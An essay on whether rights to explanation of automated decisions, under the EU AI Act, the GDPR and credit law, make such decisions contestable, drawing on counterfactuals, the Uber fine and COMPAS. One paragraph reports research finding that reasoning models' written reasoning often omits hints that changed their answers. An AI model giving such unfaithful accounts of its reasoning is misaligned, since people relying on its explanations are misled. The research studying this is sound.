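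It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, published nine days earlier, postponed much of the Act's third chapter. For systems listed in Annex III, the rules on what counts as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so people appear to have had a right to an explanation of decisions involving high-risk systems since August 2026, even though the rules that make those systems high-risk did not take effect then.

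A refused borrower could argue that Annex III already lists systems like the one her lender used, and that the legislators postponed other provisions but not Article 86. The lender could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The lender's argument seems closer to the wording, since Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, not simply to everything on the list. But on that reading, the right would formally apply without covering any systems before December 2027.

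### Decisions without a human

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR to let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision.

Breaking the existing article can still lead to a large fine. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud, and deactivated others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. Drivers whose accounts were blocked could not work. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, started the case with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170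 drivers. The fine covers Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

The Dutch regulator's fine against Uber would be the second-largest under the GDPR so far, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber plans to appeal. A company spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) called the fine disproportionate and said that Uber's policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute decisions.

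Reuters described the offence partly as a failure to inform drivers adequately, but the French regulator's account focuses on the lack of human involvement. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers. Better information alone would not have cured the later breach, because a driver can know exactly why an account was closed, for example for a low average rating, and still have no one at the company with the power to reopen it.

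## Whether explanations after the fact make a decision accountable

A decision is accountable when someone has to answer for it and the person it affects can challenge it and get it corrected. The Uber drivers had nobody to appeal to. An explanation can help people who do have someone to appeal to, if it is true and helps them show the decision was wrong. Bornstein's 2016 essay briefly describes a dispute about whether to believe post-hoc explanations of a neural network.

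### The face neuron and the bed

In Nautilus, Bornstein describes a recording in which Jason Yosinski feeds webcam video into a neural network and watches individual neurons react. Yosinski says one of them "seems to respond to faces", and the software suggests that darker eyes and rosier lips would activate it more strongly. Cynthia Rudin objects that a complex model can have many explanations, and asks, "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?"

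Yosinski can partly answer her by working backwards. His program starts with random static and adjusts it pixel by pixel until it finds the picture that activates a chosen neuron most. For AlexNet's neurons, these pictures are ghostly but recognisable. However, the program is restricted to pictures with the statistical structure of real photographs. When Yosinski removes this restriction, the program still finds an image that the network labels with maximum confidence, but the image is static.

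This supports Rudin's worry, because a rule the researchers chose helped produce the face. In Yosinski's defence, the network normally receives photographs, so a description that holds only for photographs may still be accurate in ordinary use. But it doesn't fully describe the neuron, and it is a poor guide to what the network will do with a strange input.

Dhruv Batra's group studied behaviour instead. Its network examines one small patch of a picture at a time, so the researchers could record which patches it examined, much as an eye tracker records where a person looks. They found that the network answered a question about drapes by searching for a bed. Anyone with access can test this explanation by showing the network a bedroom with bare windows and a living room with drapes. Bornstein reports no such test, but the possibility partly answers Rudin's question, because researchers can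 keep the explanations that survive testing, though a borrower who was refused a loan usually cannot run the tests.

She may not even learn that other explanations exist. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, which can produce two different sets of important features when run twice on the same model and data with different random seeds. Someone who receives only one of these sets has no reason to doubt it.

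The reasons that language models give in words can also be unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The researchers could spot the omissions because they had planted the hints, but a borrower reading a fluent explanation of why she was refused a loan has nothing to compare it with.

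Bornstein suggests that post-hoc interpretations may be "the only kind of light we can expect". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci had told him that an understanding of neural networks might look more like Darwin's *Origin of Species* than Newton's *Principia*, with a collection of partial findings rather than a few general laws. That forecast is plausible for the science, but less useful to a borrower, who needs to know about one decision. It also assumes that the lender has to use a neural network.

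### A refused loan

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income minus debt is at least 20, in thousands of euros. An applicant's file shows an income of 30 and a debt of 14. The difference is 16, so the lender refuses her. It could truthfully tell her either of two things:

- With an income of 34, she would have got the loan (34 − 14 = 20).
- With a debt of 10, she would have got the loan (30 − 10 = 20).

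Both answers are counterfactual explanations. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, proposed this kind of explanation with Chris Russell in 2017. In their version, the lender reports the closest set of facts that would have changed the result. Even in this simple case, "closest" depends on how the lender measures distance. If it adds up the changes, the two answers tie at 4 with a third, an income of 32 and a debt of 12. If it uses straight-line distance, the third answer is closest, at about 2.8.

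A lender can easily produce counterfactuals for any type of model without examining its inner workings, and they show the applicant how to get a different result next time. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* contrasts a list of the top 100 features with a statement that $200 more income would have been enough. Most applicants would surely prefer the statement about income. In 2025, the EU's top court suggested similar explanations for credit scores.

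But the applicant can't learn from either answer whether her file was right. Suppose she repaid a loan of 5 last year and the lender never recorded it. Her true debt is 9, so the difference is 21 and she should have been approved. The answer about debt might prompt her to check the lender's figure, but the answer about income probably wouldn't, and the lender decides which one she gets. She also can't learn from either one why the threshold is 20, or whether it is fair to count a mortgage the same way as a payday loan.

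Changing a result and contesting it are different aims, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain. Someone who wants to change the result accepts the decision and asks what to do next, while someone who contests it says the lender got it wrong. They define "wrong" by the lender's own standard. Let *x* be the applicant's true data, *p*(*x*) the true probability that a person with those data repays, and τ the lowest probability the lender will accept. The lender should approve her if

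*p*(*x*) > τ

In practice it has only an estimate of the probability, *p̂*, and the data in its file, *x̃*, so it approves her if

*p̂*(*x̃*) > τ

The decision is mistaken when the two tests give different answers, because of a bad model, bad data or both.

They then prove that a counterfactual alone does not give a refused loan applicant sufficient grounds for overturning the decision. Suppose it shows that the lender would have approved an almost identical applicant, and suppose the two should get the same decision. Then the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the other applicant rather than refusing her. They prove similar limits for two other popular methods.

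The proof takes the lender's aims as given and doesn't cover complaints that the aims or methods are unlawful. A counterfactual can sometimes support such complaints. In an example from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), an applicant learns that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. She then knows that the model used her age and can argue in court that it discriminated against her. But an explanation that mentions only income would not show that the model didn't use age.

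Freiesleben and colleagues propose better evidence for contesting a decision. One kind is proof that the recorded data are wrong, so they want people to be able to see their data and enter corrected values into the model. The applicant could enter a debt of 9, see an approval, and send the lender her proof of repayment. Another kind is relevant evidence that the model didn't use, such as the drafts of a student whom a program has flagged for cheating.

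They also want lenders to report how often equally good models disagree. Suppose developers could have trained 100 equally good models, and 70 would refuse the applicant while 30 would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. Picking one of them at random is therefore an unreliable way to decide her case, though this doesn't mean her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to look at her case.

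*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about current counterfactual explanations. It argues that the information people need to contest a decision is often too complex for a counterfactual or of a kind that counterfactuals cannot supply.

### Individual rights and group harms

*Slave to the Algorithm?*, a 2017 paper by Edwards and Veale, calls a right to an explanation "probably not the remedy you are looking for" in its subtitle. Edwards and Veale argue that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while algorithms typically cause harm through how they classify groups. If a lender refuses women more often than equally reliable men, each woman refused may get a letter with a true and sensible explanation about her debt, but she can't see the pattern from that letter alone.

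Their 2018 follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, adds that people rarely use the rights they already have to see their data. Those who use them effectively are mostly journalists and insiders who know how a company organises its records. An explanation often comes too late to help the person who asked. Edwards and Veale fear a "transparency fallacy", in which the right becomes a formality like clicking "agree" on an unread privacy policy. They would put more effort into making companies assess risks before deploying a system, and into letting regulators and campaign groups check whole systems for accuracy and bias.

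Explanations could even reduce the number of challenges. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports research from University College Dublin in which explaining how the AI worked raised people's trust in AI-assisted court rulings and made them less inclined to appeal unfavourable ones. Fewer appeals are welcome if the rulings are right, but they could also leave wrong rulings uncorrected.

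Still, a check of the whole system would be unlikely to find the missing repayment in one applicant's file. A lender's model can be accurate and unbiased overall while one of its records is wrong, and the applicant is the person most likely to know about the error. Regulators also depend on people like her, since Edwards and Veale say that data protection authorities may lack the staff and expertise to represent everyone. The Uber fine began with a complaint on behalf of drivers. Edwards and Veale do not want to abolish individual rights, and they accept that a right to an explanation "may be a good place to start".

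### COMPAS and the audit

Bornstein described a system-wide check in his second Nautilus essay, published on 5 December 2017. COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, based on 137 survey questions. The survey doesn't ask about race, but it asks about crime in the defendant's neighbourhood and about any difficulty getting work above the minimum wage, and the answers to these questions correlate with race.

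Journalists at ProPublica audited COMPAS by comparing its scores with later arrests, using public records from Broward County, Florida. They didn't need an explanation of how the program worked. They found that when COMPAS was wrong, it tended to overestimate the risk for black defendants and underestimate it for white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that police re-arrested more of the black defendants, so higher scores for them as a group were unsurprising.

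The two sides were using different definitions of fairness. Northpointe wanted a given score to be equally reliable for both races. ProPublica wanted the program to make each kind of mistake equally often for both. An invented example shows how a score can pass one test and fail the other:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later re-arrested | 500 | 400 |
| High-risk rating | 600, of whom 420 re-arrested (70%) | 400, of whom 280 re-arrested (70%) |
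| Low-risk rating | 400, of whom 80 re-arrested (20%) | 600, of whom 120 re-arrested (20%) |
| High-risk rating among those not re-arrested | 180 of 500 (36%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| Low-risk rating among those re-arrested | 80 of 500 (16%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

In both groups, people rated high-risk have a 70% chance of re-arrest. But among people who are not re-arrested, those in Group A are almost twice as likely to have been rated high-risk.

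No adjustment can satisfy both definitions here. Let *p* be the share of a group that police re-arrest, *v* the share of high-risk defendants whom police re-arrest, and *s* the share of re-arrested defendants who had a high-risk rating. It follows from these definitions that

share of non-re-arrested defendants with a high-risk rating = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*

If *v* and *s* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too, unless every defendant rated high-risk is re-arrested or no re-arrested defendant was rated high-risk. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, and his colleagues proved that this conflict holds in general. Kleinberg told Bornstein that it affects human decision-makers as much as algorithms. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that COMPAS could make mistakes at the same rate for both races if its designers accepted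 slightly lower accuracy for black defendants. She says this "may be a tradeoff you want to make".

Bornstein accuses Northpointe of a fallacy, and he is partly right. The arithmetic partly supports the company, because unequal re-arrest rates produce unequal errors even when a score is equally reliable for everyone. But it does not show whether a court should count one county's arrest records against a defendant somewhere else, especially since those records depend partly on whom the police chose to arrest.

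ProPublica's audit exposed a pattern that no defendant could have found from an explanation of their own score. But an audit can't justify or overturn an individual score. In the invented example, 180 of the 600 high-risk defendants in Group A are never re-arrested, and a defendant can't learn from the table whether she will be one of them or whether someone recorded one of her answers incorrectly. To check for such an error, she needs to know how the program reached her score. American courts have accepted that COMPAS's method may stay secret where, as Górski notes, the decision has a separate rationale.

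### Readable models and stated reasons

In the title of her 2019 paper, Rudin urges researchers to "stop explaining black box machine learning models" when the stakes are high, and to build readable ones instead. She argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched a model in every case would be the model, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. In the loan example, the lender could publish its rule, and the applicant could then check both numbers, spot the wrong debt, work out her own counterfactuals and argue that 20 is too high. With data like these, as in the pneumonia study, a readable model may be as accurate as a black box, or nearly so.

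Using readable models is the best of the proposals for credit, sentencing and much of medicine, but it has limits. Rudin told Bornstein that in fields such as vision, interpretations are "completely within the eye of the beholder". Górski notes that even readable models usually take some skill to follow, and that banks use interpretability mainly to improve their models, with little thought for customers. A readable rule can also be unfair. Several readable rules may be equally accurate overall but disagree about one applicant, so the lender would still owe her a reason for choosing the rule that refused her.

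Górski wants lenders to give that kind of reason. Sending a customer technical details she can't use is what Górski calls a "regulatory fiction", because it complies with the law on paper but achieves nothing. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the AI Act's demands, which may help a company choose one. But a method could rank highly and still give the customer no grounds to dispute the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the same point from Edwards and Veale: even an accurate list of what influenced a decision explains little to someone who can't use it to dispute the result or get a mistake fixed.

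Górski compares the lender to a judge. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not an account of the judge's neurons or mood. A lender should likewise set out the facts it relied on, the legal and contractual rules, and why they lead to a refusal. Górski interprets the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive as imposing this duty. The directive gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation whenever automated processing of personal data is "involved" in a credit assessment, a looser requirement than the GDPR's, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Górski also argues that, for consumer credit, the directive applies instead of Article 86 of the AI Act.

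Such a duty could have helped in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where opaque risk tools contributed to discrimination against families. Officials relied on the results because the "computer said so", in Górski's phrase. An official who had to justify each decision would have needed to find a better reason or drop the case. *An Uninterpretable Right* gives less reason for hope about writing such duties into law. It calls explanation rights "reassuring but ultimately misleading", because legal and machine reasoning do not match.

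One problem with Górski's comparison is that a judge's written reasons may differ from what actually swayed the judge. A lender could also write a persuasive letter about an applicant's debt when its model had rejected the application for another reason. One way to check is to change the stated fact and run the model again. If the model still rejects the application with the debt set to zero, debt did not decide the case.
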